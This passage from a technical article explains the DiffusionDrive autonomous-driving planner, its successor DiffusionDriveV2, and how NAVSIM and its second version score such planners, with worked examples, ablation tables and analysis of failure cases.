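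The formula is the same as before, with an anchor in place of the recorded trajectory. The noise schedule has 1,000 levels, and DiffusionDrive uses only the lowest 50, hence the name "truncated diffusion". Two denoising steps are enough because the starting points already resemble driving trajectories.

A transformer decoder carries out each step, and it processes every candidate in the same way:

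1. It looks up TransFuser's top-down features at the places the candidate passes through.
2. It attends to the queries with which the network detects other vehicles.
3. It outputs a correction to the candidate's waypoints and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Each denoising step runs two of these decoder layers in sequence, and the second refines the output of the first. The layers let DiffusionDrive, unlike TransFuser, compare its planned waypoints with the detected vehicles.

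During training, the anchor closest to the human trajectory gets the label $y_k=1$ and all the others get 0. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\Big[\,y_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\hat\tau_k,\tau_{\text{human}})+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(\hat s_k,y_k)\Big] ,$$

where $\hat\tau_k$ is the corrected candidate and $\hat s_k$ its confidence score. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the familiar sum of absolute distances to the human's waypoints. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln\hat s_k$ for the closest anchor and $-\ln(1-\hat s_k)$ for each of the others, so it pushes one score towards 1 and 19 towards 0. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

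### A junction with three anchors

Suppose the model has only three anchors and the car is approaching a junction. After 4 seconds, the "straight on" anchor ends 32 metres ahead, the "stop" anchor 6 metres ahead, and the "left turn" anchor 14 metres ahead and 12 metres to the left. Coordinates are scaled so that 1 stands for 40 metres, and $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.9975. The noise then has a weight of 0.05, which corresponds to 2 metres. If the random numbers for the left turn's end point are 0.5 and −1, that point moves to about 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left.

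The decoder looks up the scene features along this shifted path, and its correction moves the end point to 13.5 metres ahead and 12.5 to the left. The human driver in the recording ended 13 metres ahead and 13 to the left. The "left turn" anchor is the closest to the human's trajectory, so training compares this candidate with that trajectory, and the candidate's last waypoint adds $0.5+0.5=1$ metre to the loss.

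If the confidence scores are 0.7 for the left turn, 0.2 for going straight and 0.1 for stopping, they add 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11 to the loss (with $\lambda=1$). In use, the planner would output the left turn.

Now suppose a bus is standing just beyond the junction and the "straight on" candidate runs into it. This candidate adds 0.22 to the loss, just as it would if the road were empty. Because $y_k$ is 0, its shape does not affect the loss, and the target for its score is 0 whether or not the path is safe. The confidence score therefore estimates which manoeuvre a human driver would choose here, and it reflects safety only to the extent that human choices do.

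The "straight on" anchor is trained in other scenes, where the driver went straight on. But in most of those scenes going straight on was a good idea, so the network has few examples of how to adapt the manoeuvre to a blocked road.

### Where the four extra points come from

Liao and colleagues built DiffusionDrive up from TransFuser in three steps and measured each on NAVSIM:

| Planner | What changed | PDM score | Diversity $D$ | Denoising steps | Frames per second |
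|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | (starting point) | 84.0 | 0% | none | 60 |
| TransfuserDP | standard diffusion | 84.6 | 11% | 20 | 7 |
| TransfuserTD | anchors and truncated diffusion | 85.7 | 70% | 2 | 27 |
| DiffusionDrive | new decoder | 88.1 | 74% | 2 | 45 |

The decoder does the most to improve the chosen trajectory, accounting for 2.4 points of the total 4.1-point gain, compared with 1.1 for truncation and 0.6 for standard diffusion. The anchors used in truncated diffusion do more to diversify the candidates, with truncation adding 59 percentage points to diversity and the decoder adding 4.

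However, that split depends on the order in which the parts are added. In *Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive*, Liao, Chen and colleagues also trained the complete model with a single anchor, a path extrapolated from the car's current motion. This version had the new decoder but no choice of manoeuvres, and it scored 84.7, only 0.7 points more than TransFuser. Anchors and truncation with the old decoder added 1.7 points, and all the parts together added 4.1, so much of the gain comes from the combination. The anchors don't seem to be tied to one dataset, since a DiffusionDrive trained in CARLA with the NAVSIM anchors also beat TransFuser there.

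Within the decoder, the lookup along the path matters most. Without it or attention to other vehicles, the score fell to 55.1. The lookup alone raised it to 87.1, attention to vehicles alone to 85.1, and both together to 87.4. The second decoder layer accounted for the remaining gain. Adding attention to vehicles on top of the lookup did not reduce collisions (the no-collision component went from 98.2 to 98.0), which is a little surprising because this attention connects each path with the cars around it. Most of DiffusionDrive's advantage over TransFuser comes from staying on the drivable area more often (in 96.2% of scenes instead of 92.8%) and making more progress.

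Repeated denoising contributes very little. DiffusionDrive scored 87.9 with one step and 88.1 with either two or three. In practice the model is close to a network that corrects 20 template trajectories once and then ranks them. The number of templates matters more. Starting from 10 noisy trajectories instead of 20 lowered the score to 84.9, probably because half the manoeuvres were missing, while starting from 40 raised it only to 88.2.

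### Candidates that nothing corrects

*DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), by Zou, Chen and colleagues including Liao, criticises the original model because training improves one candidate per scene and places no constraint on the other 19, the gap shown in the bus example. The planner therefore produces many poor trajectories alongside the good ones. It relies on a fairly small scoring network to reject the poor ones, and that network may fail in unfamiliar scenes.

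Measurements support the first half of this criticism. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's candidates on NAVSIM's training scenes failed the collision test and 15.8% left the drivable area, or about three of the 20 in each case. For MeanFuser, a newer planner that generates only eight candidates, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Zou and colleagues ranked each scene's candidates by their actual PDM score. DiffusionDrive's best candidate averaged 93.5, but its top ten averaged only 75.3.

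Song and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that several models, including DiffusionDrive, produce candidates that still cluster around the human's trajectory. This is inconsistent with DiffusionDrive's diversity figures and with its loss, which pulls only the closest candidate towards the human's path. Their argument fits TransfuserDP much better. Their own planner, DIVER, pairs each candidate with a different reference trajectory and adds rewards for diversity and safety. It scored 88.3 in Zou and colleagues' comparison, practically the same as DiffusionDrive.

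### Reinforcement learning in DiffusionDriveV2

DiffusionDriveV2 starts from the trained DiffusionDrive and trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model tries out trajectories and learns from a reward for each result instead of from the human example. Training can therefore cover all 20 anchors in every scene, including those for manoeuvres the human driver did not choose.

For each anchor $k$, the model generates a group of $G$ variations. To create them, Zou and colleagues stretch or shrink the whole trajectory by two random factors, one for the forward direction and one for the sideways direction. Separate noise on every waypoint would produce jagged paths. Each variation $j$ receives a reward $r_{k,j}$, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

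$$A_{k,j}=\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})} .$$

A positive advantage $A$ makes the variation more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Variations are compared only within one anchor because, if left turns were compared with driving straight on, training would usually favour the more common manoeuvre and the modes would collapse again.

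But comparing trajectories within a group doesn't measure their absolute quality. If all the left turns hit a pedestrian, the least bad of them could still get a positive advantage. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the advantage with −1 for any trajectory that collides and set all other negative values to 0. For example, if four left turns have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the last because of a collision, their advantages are 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70. The replacement changes only the last value, to −1. If all four collided, each would get −1. A small imitation term remains in the loss to stop the model from drifting too far from human driving.

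A new selector also replaces the confidence score. It shortlists trajectories, then compares those in more detail. It learns from measured trajectory quality instead of human choices.

DiffusionDriveV2 scored 91.2, 3.1 points more than DiffusionDrive. Ego progress rose from 82.2 to 87.5 and drivable area compliance from 96.2 to 97.9, while the collision component hardly changed (98.2 to 98.3). In shorter training runs, comparing variations across all anchors instead of within each one lowered the score by 0.9 points, and adding noise to every waypoint lowered it by 0.4.

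DiffusionDriveV2 reached 85.5 on the extended score, the EPDMS, while Li and colleagues list the original DiffusionDrive at 88.3. The successor's lower total probably comes from a different version of the evaluation code, since the two models' component scores are similar and Rao and colleagues mention a corrected version.

The candidates themselves changed as intended:

| Planner | Diversity (Zou and colleagues' measure) | Best candidate | Top five | Top ten |
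|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransfuserTD | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

Reinforcement learning mostly removed bad candidates. The best candidate improved by 1.4 points and the top ten by 9.1, but the candidates became somewhat less diverse.

The TransfuserTD row shows complete collapse, which is puzzling because Liao and colleagues measured a diversity of 70% for a model of that name. Zou and colleagues use a different measure, the average distance between candidates relative to the length of the trajectories. It gives little weight to narrow paths lying side by side, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Zou and colleagues also discuss this row as an example of ordinary diffusion, so it isn't clear that both papers tested the same model. DiffusionDrive's candidates are diverse by both measures.

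### Bad candidates or bad choices?

When DiffusionDrive outputs a bad plan, either it had no good candidate trajectory or it ranked the candidates wrongly. Researchers tell which happened by finding, afterwards, the candidate that would have scored best in each scene. Besides DiffusionDrive and its successor, the table includes the planner from *Vault* (2026) and QualiDrive, the planner from *From Likelihood to Utility* (2026).

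| Planner | Candidates | Measure | Chosen plan | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | PDMS | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 20 | PDMS | 91.2 | 94.9 |
| Vault | 1,024 | PDMS | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | EPDMS | 88.3 | 95.9 |
| QualiDrive | 512 | EPDMS | 92.7 | 98.6 |

All of these planners regularly pass over a better plan. For DiffusionDrive, Li and colleagues also give the figures for each component. At least one of the 20 candidates stays on the drivable area in 99.3% of test scenes, while the chosen plan does so in 96.3%. In roughly four out of five scenes where the plan leaves the road, then, the planner had a candidate that did not. (That candidate may have had some other fault.)

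Ranking may not be the whole problem. The best candidate can only be identified in hindsight, because scoring it requires the recorded movements of all other road users over the next 4 seconds. No selector in a car could match that choice. The best candidate's score also rises with the number of candidates, partly by luck.

Two teams isolated the ranking stage by keeping DiffusionDrive's candidates and replacing only the confidence score. The selector from DiffusionDriveV2 raised the PDM score from 88.1 to 89.1. Li and colleagues reached 89.5 with nine small networks that each predict one component of the EPDMS. Predicting the components raised the score to 89.3, and the rest of the gain came from extra training examples that narrowly avoid or narrowly commit a violation. Better ranking therefore recovers 1 to 1.4 of the 5.4 points between the chosen plan and the best candidate. Both scorers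 learn from the kind of measurement the benchmark uses, so part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. A higher total also isn't always safer. The DiffusionDriveV2 selector raised the original model's progress component from 82.2 to 86.8 but lowered its collision component from 98.2 to 97.2.

With that same selector, DiffusionDriveV2's candidates scored 91.2 and the original's scored 89.1. Better generation therefore added 2.1 points, twice as much as the better selector did. A good candidate was nearly always available already, so the gain probably came from having fewer bad ones. The selector might choose any bad candidate by mistake, and reinforcement learning removed many of them.

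Work on other planners also suggests that a better or larger set of candidates helps only if the scorer can choose well from it. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, improved the candidates of their own diffusion planner without changing its selector, which had learned by imitation. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, the best candidate's score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the chosen plan's score fell slightly, from 89.82 to 89.64. The direction was the same in all five training runs. Rao and colleagues added 960 candidates to the top 64 from each of six planners, which did not include DiffusionDrive. The best available plan improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the plan that a single scorer picked got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

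Pei and colleagues then improved each stage of their planner separately. In simulations where other road users react, better candidate training raised the driving score from 83.95 to 87.11 with the selector fixed, and a better selector raised it from 83.29 to 87.11 with the candidates fixed, so the two stages mattered about equally. The selector's early choices also had lasting effects. When two selectors each controlled the car for the first 4 seconds of separate runs and the same planner then took over, the runs that began with the better selector finished 1.9 points ahead.

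The generator's internal values already contain some of the information needed to choose a better trajectory. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to predict which of 16 candidates would turn out best. They tested it on three diffusion planners, again not including DiffusionDrive. On NAVSIM, a random pick from ReCogDrive-IL's candidates scored 86.1, the probe's pick 87.1 and the best candidate 90.1. For HDP, another of the planners, the scores were 88.6, 89.1 and 90.9. The probe needed only the values from the first denoising step, and for HDP, using values from the last step instead added only 0.03 points. However, the probe put only 48.7% of ReCogDrive-IL's candidate pairs in the right order, which is no better than chance, so its gain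 probably comes from avoiding the clearly bad candidates.

Ranking is hard partly because a small change in a trajectory can greatly change its score. In one scene that Rao and colleagues examined, two requested end points only 5 centimetres apart produced trajectories with PDM scores of 100 and 0. A scorer has to distinguish such trajectories even though its inputs are almost identical. On the enlarged sets of candidates, requiring two scorers from different planners to agree raised the chosen plan's score by 1.5 to 2.3 points compared with a single scorer. The researchers' complete method also searches for new trajectories around the existing ones. Applied to a planner that already scored 94.9, it raised about 102 of 198 zero-scoring plans above zero but reduced 41 others to zero. It takes a median of 1.3 seconds per scene, which is far too slow for a car that has to replan several times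 a second.

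## Scoring one plan at a time on recorded drives

Before NAVSIM, researchers usually tested end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives made for tasks such as object detection. They measured how far each plan lay from the human driver's path and how often it would have hit something. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar readings, with no camera or LiDAR data. The network's average distance error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras or LiDAR.

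The past path is a questionable input because a human driver produced it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, left it out and gave their network, Ego-MLP, only the car's current speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a route instruction. It still roughly matched UniAD and VAD, two much larger planners that use cameras:

| Planner | Distance from human path | Plans that collide | Plans that cross a kerb |
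|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, no own motion in its input | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, no own motion in its input | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A baseline with no neural network, which just continues straight at the current speed, came closer to the human's path than UniAD or VAD did without data on the car's own motion. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of straight driving, where the next three seconds look much like the last three. VAD had apparently also learned to continue the car's current motion. When Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blank ones, its object detection broke down but its plans hardly got worse. Its plans became absurd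 when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

The results also depended on the measure. Ego-MLP and UniAD had the same collision rate, but Ego-MLP did nearly twice as badly on the kerb test, which Li and colleagues added themselves. *NAVSIM* also points out that most planners on nuScenes received a route instruction derived from where the human driver ended up, so the input contained part of the answer.

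### How NAVSIM selects its scenes

NAVSIM measures plans by the PDM score instead of distance, and it takes its scenes from OpenScene, a set of 120 hours of recorded driving. Most of this driving is as uneventful as in nuScenes. A plan that keeps the car's current speed and heading averages 79 points on the full recordings, compared with 91 for the human drivers.

NAVSIM therefore drops every scene in which the constant-speed plan scores above 80, because such a scene requires no decision. It also drops every scene in which the human drive scores below 80, since a low human score often meant a labelling error, such as a misplaced box around a parked car. About 103,000 training scenes and 12,146 test scenes remain. On the test scenes, the constant-speed plan scores 20.6 and the human drive 94.8. The route instruction, which comes from the map, is "left" or "right" if the route 20 metres ahead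 lies more than 2 metres to that side.

*CausalDrive* (2026) counts only 136 scenes in the same test set. These are presumably the longer recordings that the 12,146 moments come from. If so, many test moments show the same street a few seconds apart, and a planner that misjudges one bend can fail at several of them.

The constant-speed plan was bound to do badly after this filtering, so its low score proves little. A better check is a network like Ego-MLP, trained on NAVSIM's data with only speed, acceleration and the route instruction as inputs. It scores 65.6, far below TransFuser's 84.0. TransFuser still scores 81.8 without speed and acceleration, so most of its performance must come from its sensors. Limiting its view to the front camera's 60 degrees lowers its score slightly more, to 80.3.

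### Turning sub-scores into failures

The components of the PDM score show where the two planners differ. *NAVSIM* gives them for TransFuser, and Liao and colleagues for DiffusionDrive:

| Component | No sensors | TransFuser | DiffusionDrive | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 93.0 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Stays on drivable area | 77.3 | 92.8 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Time to collision | 83.6 | 92.8 | 94.7 | 100 |
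| Comfort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 62.8 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| PDM score | 65.6 | 84.0 | 88.1 | 94.8 |

A plan scores 1 for staying in the drivable area and 0 for leaving it, so the average score shows how often each model fails. TransFuser leaves the drivable area in 7.2% of the 12,146 scenes, or about 875, and DiffusionDrive in 3.8%, or about 460. Collisions are harder to count, because a plan loses only half a point for hitting a traffic cone, but a full point for hitting a road user. If every lost point came from hitting a road user, TransFuser would have about 280 such collisions and DiffusionDrive about 220.

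DiffusionDrive almost halves TransFuser's number of road exits, but its advantage in collisions is small and may only reflect variation between training runs. Across three training runs, TransFuser's collision component ranged from 97.7 to 98.0, close to DiffusionDrive's 98.2. Its drivable area component ranged from 91.3 to 93.0, well below DiffusionDrive's 96.2.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns against multiplying the averages in the table to work out how much each failure lowers the score, because NAVSIM multiplies the components within each scene and then averages the results. For DiffusionDrive, multiplying the averages gives 85.4 instead of 88.1. The true score is higher because the losses overlap. A plan that runs into a car usually fails the time-to-collision check as well, but the second failure can't lower its score because the collision has already made it zero.

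### The 653 plans that score zero

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports that 653 of DiffusionDrive's 12,146 plans score zero, or about one in 19. The car leaves the drivable area in 448 of these plans and stays on it in the other 205.

These few plans account for most of the gap between DiffusionDrive's score and the human driver's. Without the 653 plans that scored zero, DiffusionDrive averages about 93.1, within two points of the human's 94.8. A typical DiffusionDrive plan is nearly as good as the human's by this measure.

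Sural and Rajkumar illustrate the failures with five scenes, all of which their own method corrects:

- In one, the planned path runs off the paved surface.
- In two, the plan departs from the intended direction of travel.
- In another, the car drives into pedestrians who are crossing the road, where stopping early would have avoided them.
- In the last, the path passes too close to an oncoming vehicle and hits it. A slight change of course is enough to prevent this.

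They list three causes of a zero: hitting a moving object, leaving the drivable area, and moving in a direction very different from the intended one, such as going straight on when told to turn right. The third does not match NAVSIM's rules. According to Dauner and colleagues, NAVSIM's "driving direction compliance" measures the distance driven in oncoming traffic and does not count towards the PDM score. A car that misses its turn loses progress, but it scores zero only if the wrong path also takes it off the drivable area or into a collision. That is probably what happened in the two direction examples.

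The totals support this reading. DiffusionDrive's collision component is 1.8 points short of 100, or about 219 full collisions, which is enough to explain all 205 zeros on the drivable area without a third cause. The first cause on the list is slightly too narrow, since hitting a parked car brings the score to zero just as hitting a moving one does.

Some zeros are much less serious than others, though Sural and Rajkumar call them all catastrophic failures. A plan fails the drivable area test if any corner of the box around the car crosses the edge at any time in the 4 seconds, so clipping the edge by a few centimetres gets the same zero as driving along the pavement. The box is also somewhat larger than the car. Human drivers fail the test in 3.0% of the unfiltered training recordings, and Dauner and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the oversized box and wrong labels. This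 doesn't excuse DiffusionDrive's 448 exits, because the filter kept only scenes in which the human passed, but nobody can tell from the count alone how many of them would have been dangerous.

The failure rate in ordinary driving is presumably lower than one in 19, because the filter removed the easy scenes.

### A remedy that needs a map

Sural and Rajkumar's planner, DriveSafer, starts from DiffusionDrive and changes both its training and its final choice of plan. Training gains three penalties: one for waypoints outside the drivable area, one for jerky motion, and one for coming too close to other road users. The last of these is

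$$\max(0,\;d_{\text{col}}-d),$$

averaged over all waypoints and nearby road users, where $d$ is the distance to the other road user and $d_{\text{col}}$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 3 metres, a car 2 metres away adds a penalty of 1, and a car 5 metres away adds nothing. In training, the positions of other road users come from the recording. For use on the road, DriveSafer has to predict them, which DiffusionDrive does not do, since it detects only where vehicles are now. The researchers therefore added a small layer that forecasts their movements.

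The second change adds a safety check before the car follows a plan. DriveSafer creates variations of DiffusionDrive's top-ranked trajectory by changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. At motorway speed a car covers about 100 metres in 4 seconds, so even a tiny change in heading moves the end of the path by about a metre. DriveSafer then adds the trajectories ranked second and third, tests them all against the map and the predicted traffic, and outputs the safest.

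| | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that score zero | 653 | 340 | −48% |
| of these, off the drivable area | 448 | 154 | −66% |
| of these, on the drivable area | 205 | 186 | −9% |
| PDM score | 88.1 | 90.3 | +2.2 |

Nearly all of DriveSafer's improvement comes from more plans staying on the road. The number of plans that scored zero only because of a collision barely fell, despite the new penalty and the traffic forecast. Plans that avoid a zero average about 93 under both planners, so DriveSafer's higher score comes from having fewer zeros.

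The improvement also depends on information DiffusionDrive doesn't have. DriveSafer needs a map of the drivable area while driving, and it assumes the car's position is known to within a fraction of a lane. Sural and Rajkumar consider this reasonable for many modern automated vehicles. But NAVSIM doesn't give the map to the planners it tests and uses it to score them, so DriveSafer can check its plans in advance against something close to the benchmark's own test. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of their two changes, so it is unclear how many of the 294 road exits would still be corrected without the map.

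Other results suggest that the map matters a lot, though some of the improvement is possible without it. DiffusionDriveV2, which was trained with reinforcement learning and drives without a map, stays on the drivable area in 97.9% of scenes. It has about 255 exits, roughly midway between DiffusionDrive and DriveSafer. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner whose progress NAVSIM uses as its reference, does receive the map, along with the true positions of all road users. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists its drivable area component at 99.8, or about 24 exits.

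PDM-Closed also shows that a map does not prevent every failure. Sural and Rajkumar write that simple rule-based planners easily avoid the kind of failures seen in DiffusionDrive. This is true of leaving the road, but PDM-Closed's collision component is only 94.6, so it loses three times as many points to collisions as DiffusionDrive.

### Overtaking the human driver

DiffusionDrive is now well behind the leading models. In October 2026, *FPD-Drive* (2026) listed five models that score at least as high as the human drive. The table shows three of them, along with an older leader, DrivoR:

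| Planner | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 98.2 | 96.2 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| FPD-Drive-Pro | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.1 | 95.5 |

*DriveZero* (2026) presents its planner as the first end-to-end model to outperform the human driver on this test. The planner learned without human trajectories. Its teacher, another planner trained by reinforcement learning with the true positions of all objects, scores 95.8. FPD-Drive also learns from a privileged teacher, which is given camera images from the next few seconds of the recording. Even this teacher scores only 95.6 when it uses a learned scorer to choose among its own candidates.

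These models now outscore the human drive because they make more progress, but the human drive is still safer. The human drive loses significant points only on progress, and $(5\times0.875+5+2)/12$ gives its score of 94.8. FPD-Drive-Pro gets further along the route in 4 seconds and gains more points from this than it loses through collisions and leaving the road. Its component scores imply that up to about 170 of its plans score zero, compared with 653 for DiffusionDrive and none for the human.

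The human's safety record is perfect partly because the filter removed every scene in which the human scored zero. Before filtering, human drivers in the training recordings averaged 90.9. The comparison is therefore unfair to the models on safety. It also underrates the human on progress, which is measured against a rule-based planner that people had no reason to keep up with.

*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls the test set largely saturated. The five leading models in the *FPD-Drive* comparison score within 0.7 points of each other. TransFuser's three training runs differed by 1.1 points, so the ranking of these five may be partly due to chance.

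### A high score without seeing the traffic

NAVSIM was meant to prevent planners from doing well without looking at the road. Löwens and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing DrivoR's camera images with stored image features from earlier drives. For each test scene, their planner, MemoryDrivoR, looks up to ten training scenes recorded within 20 metres of the car's position. The stored features show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but contain nothing about the vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights in the current scene.

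| DrivoR's inputs, besides speed, acceleration and route instruction | PDM score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 72.9 |
| detailed map | 86.6 |
| memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| current camera images | 93.7 |

MemoryDrivoR scores three points more than DiffusionDrive without seeing a single road user. Its collision component, 98.3, is also as good as DiffusionDrive's.

The car's motion at the start of the scene and the model's caution seem to make this possible. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light or a queue, the car's speed and acceleration show it, and the model can use the remembered crossing or junction to estimate where to stop. Because the plan covers only 4 seconds, continuing the human's manoeuvre is often enough. Löwens and colleagues found that MemoryDrivoR drives more slowly than the version with cameras, especially where dense traffic is likely. It makes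 less progress (86.0 instead of 90.0) but meets fewer vehicles.

Memorised streets are an unlikely explanation for planners' NAVSIM scores, even though the benchmark's training and test scenes overlap geographically. With all Pittsburgh scenes removed from its training data, the camera version of DrivoR improved from 39.0 to 42.7 in that city on NAVSIM's second version.

MemoryDrivoR needs the car's exact position, which NAVSIM doesn't normally supply. The experiment tested only DrivoR, so it doesn't show that DiffusionDrive ignores traffic. But since a planner can score 91 without seeing any traffic, DiffusionDrive's 88.1 is only weak evidence that it reacts well to other road users. Replacing the cameras with memories works much less well when the model has to drive. On Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and the initial speed provides no clues, it cut DrivoR's success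 rate from 30.5% to 9.5%.

### Traffic that ignores the plan

Other road users in NAVSIM only replay the recording, so a plan can look worse or better than it is. For example, if the planner pulls out at a junction in front of an approaching van, the van drives into the car's side because it had no reason to slow down in the recording. NAVSIM counts this as the planner's fault and scores the plan zero, although a real driver might have braked in time.

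If a planner brakes hard for no reason on an open road, with another car close behind, that car runs into it. NAVSIM does not count rear-end collisions against the planner, so the plan loses only some points for progress and perhaps for comfort. Other drivers in the test cannot respond to the planner, so it can also score well without ever using negotiation skills such as edging forward until another driver gives way.

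*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* notes that the planner also never has to recover from its own mistakes, because every scene starts at the position and speed that a human driver chose.

For the same reason, we can't infer the number of crashes from the 653 zeros. A car that keeps replanning might correct some of these plans in time, and some plans that passed the test have a small error that would grow if the car kept driving.

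## Recorded scenes made harder

In NAVSIM's first version, the planner always starts from a position that a human driver chose. The second version adds positions that the human never reached, to test whether the planner can recover after drifting off course. Challenger inserts an aggressive driver into recorded traffic, and WOD-E2E, from the driverless taxi company Waymo, consists entirely of rare events. Unlike a simulator, none of the three benchmarks lets the planner continue driving from where its own errors have taken it, though NAVSIM's second version approximates this.

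### Two plans, four seconds apart

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) splits the test into two stages. The first stage is much like the original NAVSIM, except that other vehicles react to the car by following simple rules. Pedestrians still move as they did in the recording.

The second stage starts the car from positions it might have reached 4 seconds later. Cao and colleagues placed these around the point the human driver had reached by then, every half metre up to 2 metres to either side and every 5 metres along the road. Along the road, the positions range from the shortest distance in which the car could have stopped to the farthest it could have travelled. The researchers gave each position a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from a similar human trajectory. They discarded positions that already broke a rule, such as those off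 the road, which left about 12 per scene.

No camera recorded the street from these positions, so Cao and colleagues compute the images with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method rebuilds a scene from recorded images as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and renders it from a new viewpoint. It takes one to two hours per scene, but only once, because all planners receive the same images. Each planner makes a new 4-second plan from each position.

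The positions closest to the end of the planner's first trajectory count most. If position $i$ lies $d_i$ metres from that end point, its weight is

$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1\ \text{m}^2 .$$

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, and the scene's score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

Suppose the first plan ends half a metre to the right of the human's position. The view rendered from that point gets 63% of the weight, and the views from the human's position and from one metre to the right get 18% each. If the planner scores 0.9 from the first two positions but leaves the road from the third, scoring zero, its second-stage score is about 0.73. Multiplying that by a first-stage score of 0.9 gives a total of 0.66. The half-metre drift now affects the result, whereas the first version would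 probably ignore it.

The test is much coarser along the road than across it. If a plan ends 2 metres short of the nearest row of positions, that row still gets almost all the weight, because the next row is 3 metres away and the weights fall steeply with distance. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that when a plan ends so far from every position that all the weights round to zero, the evaluation code counts all positions equally.

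### The extended PDM score

Both stages use the extended PDM score, or EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,(\text{EP}+\text{TTC})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{HC}+\text{EC})}{16} .$$

NC, DAC, EP and TTC are the collision, drivable area, progress and time-to-collision terms from the original score. DDC penalises driving against traffic, TLC running a red light, and LK failing to keep to the lane. History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) replace the old comfort term. *DriveWLA* (2026) describes HC as how smoothly the plan continues the car's previous motion, and EC as how well successive plans agree where they overlap. A plan that is perfect except for lane keeping scores $14/16$, or 0.875, but one that leaves the drivable area still scores 0.

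A violation does not count against a model if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for example by entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. This avoids penalizing models for sensible driving or for labelling errors, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

Many papers report an EPDMS for only the 12,146 ordinary test scenes and leave out the second stage. Zou and colleagues report 85.5 for DiffusionDriveV2 "on NAVSIM v2", and that score comes from this easier test. Cao and colleagues discourage this because the scores look comparable to two-stage results but aren't.

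### How the planners do on the hard split

The official two-stage test set, called the hard split, contains demanding scenes such as unprotected turns and dense traffic. Cao and colleagues put it at 450 real and 5,462 rendered observations, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* gives the same numbers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, tested Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DiffusionDrive on it. They retrained both without LiDAR to match the benchmark's inputs, so neither the full TransFuser nor the original DiffusionDrive took part. The table shows the score in the first stage, then in the second:

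| | LTF | DiffusionDrive | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.3 → 79.4 | 96.8 → 80.1 | 94.4 → 88.1 |
| Drivable area | 80.2 → 69.0 | 86.0 → 72.8 | 98.8 → 90.6 |
| Driving direction | 97.8 → 85.6 | 98.8 → 84.4 | 100 → 96.3 |
| Traffic lights | 99.3 → 98.5 | 99.3 → 98.4 | 99.5 → 98.5 |
| Time to collision | 96.2 → 76.7 | 95.8 → 76.6 | 93.5 → 83.1 |
| Lane keeping | 92.9 → 47.9 | 96.7 → 46.4 | 99.3 → 73.7 |
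| Extended comfort | 71.1 → 70.6 | 79.6 → 72.8 | 36.0 → 25.4 |
| Combined EPDMS | 24.4 | 27.5 | 51.3 |

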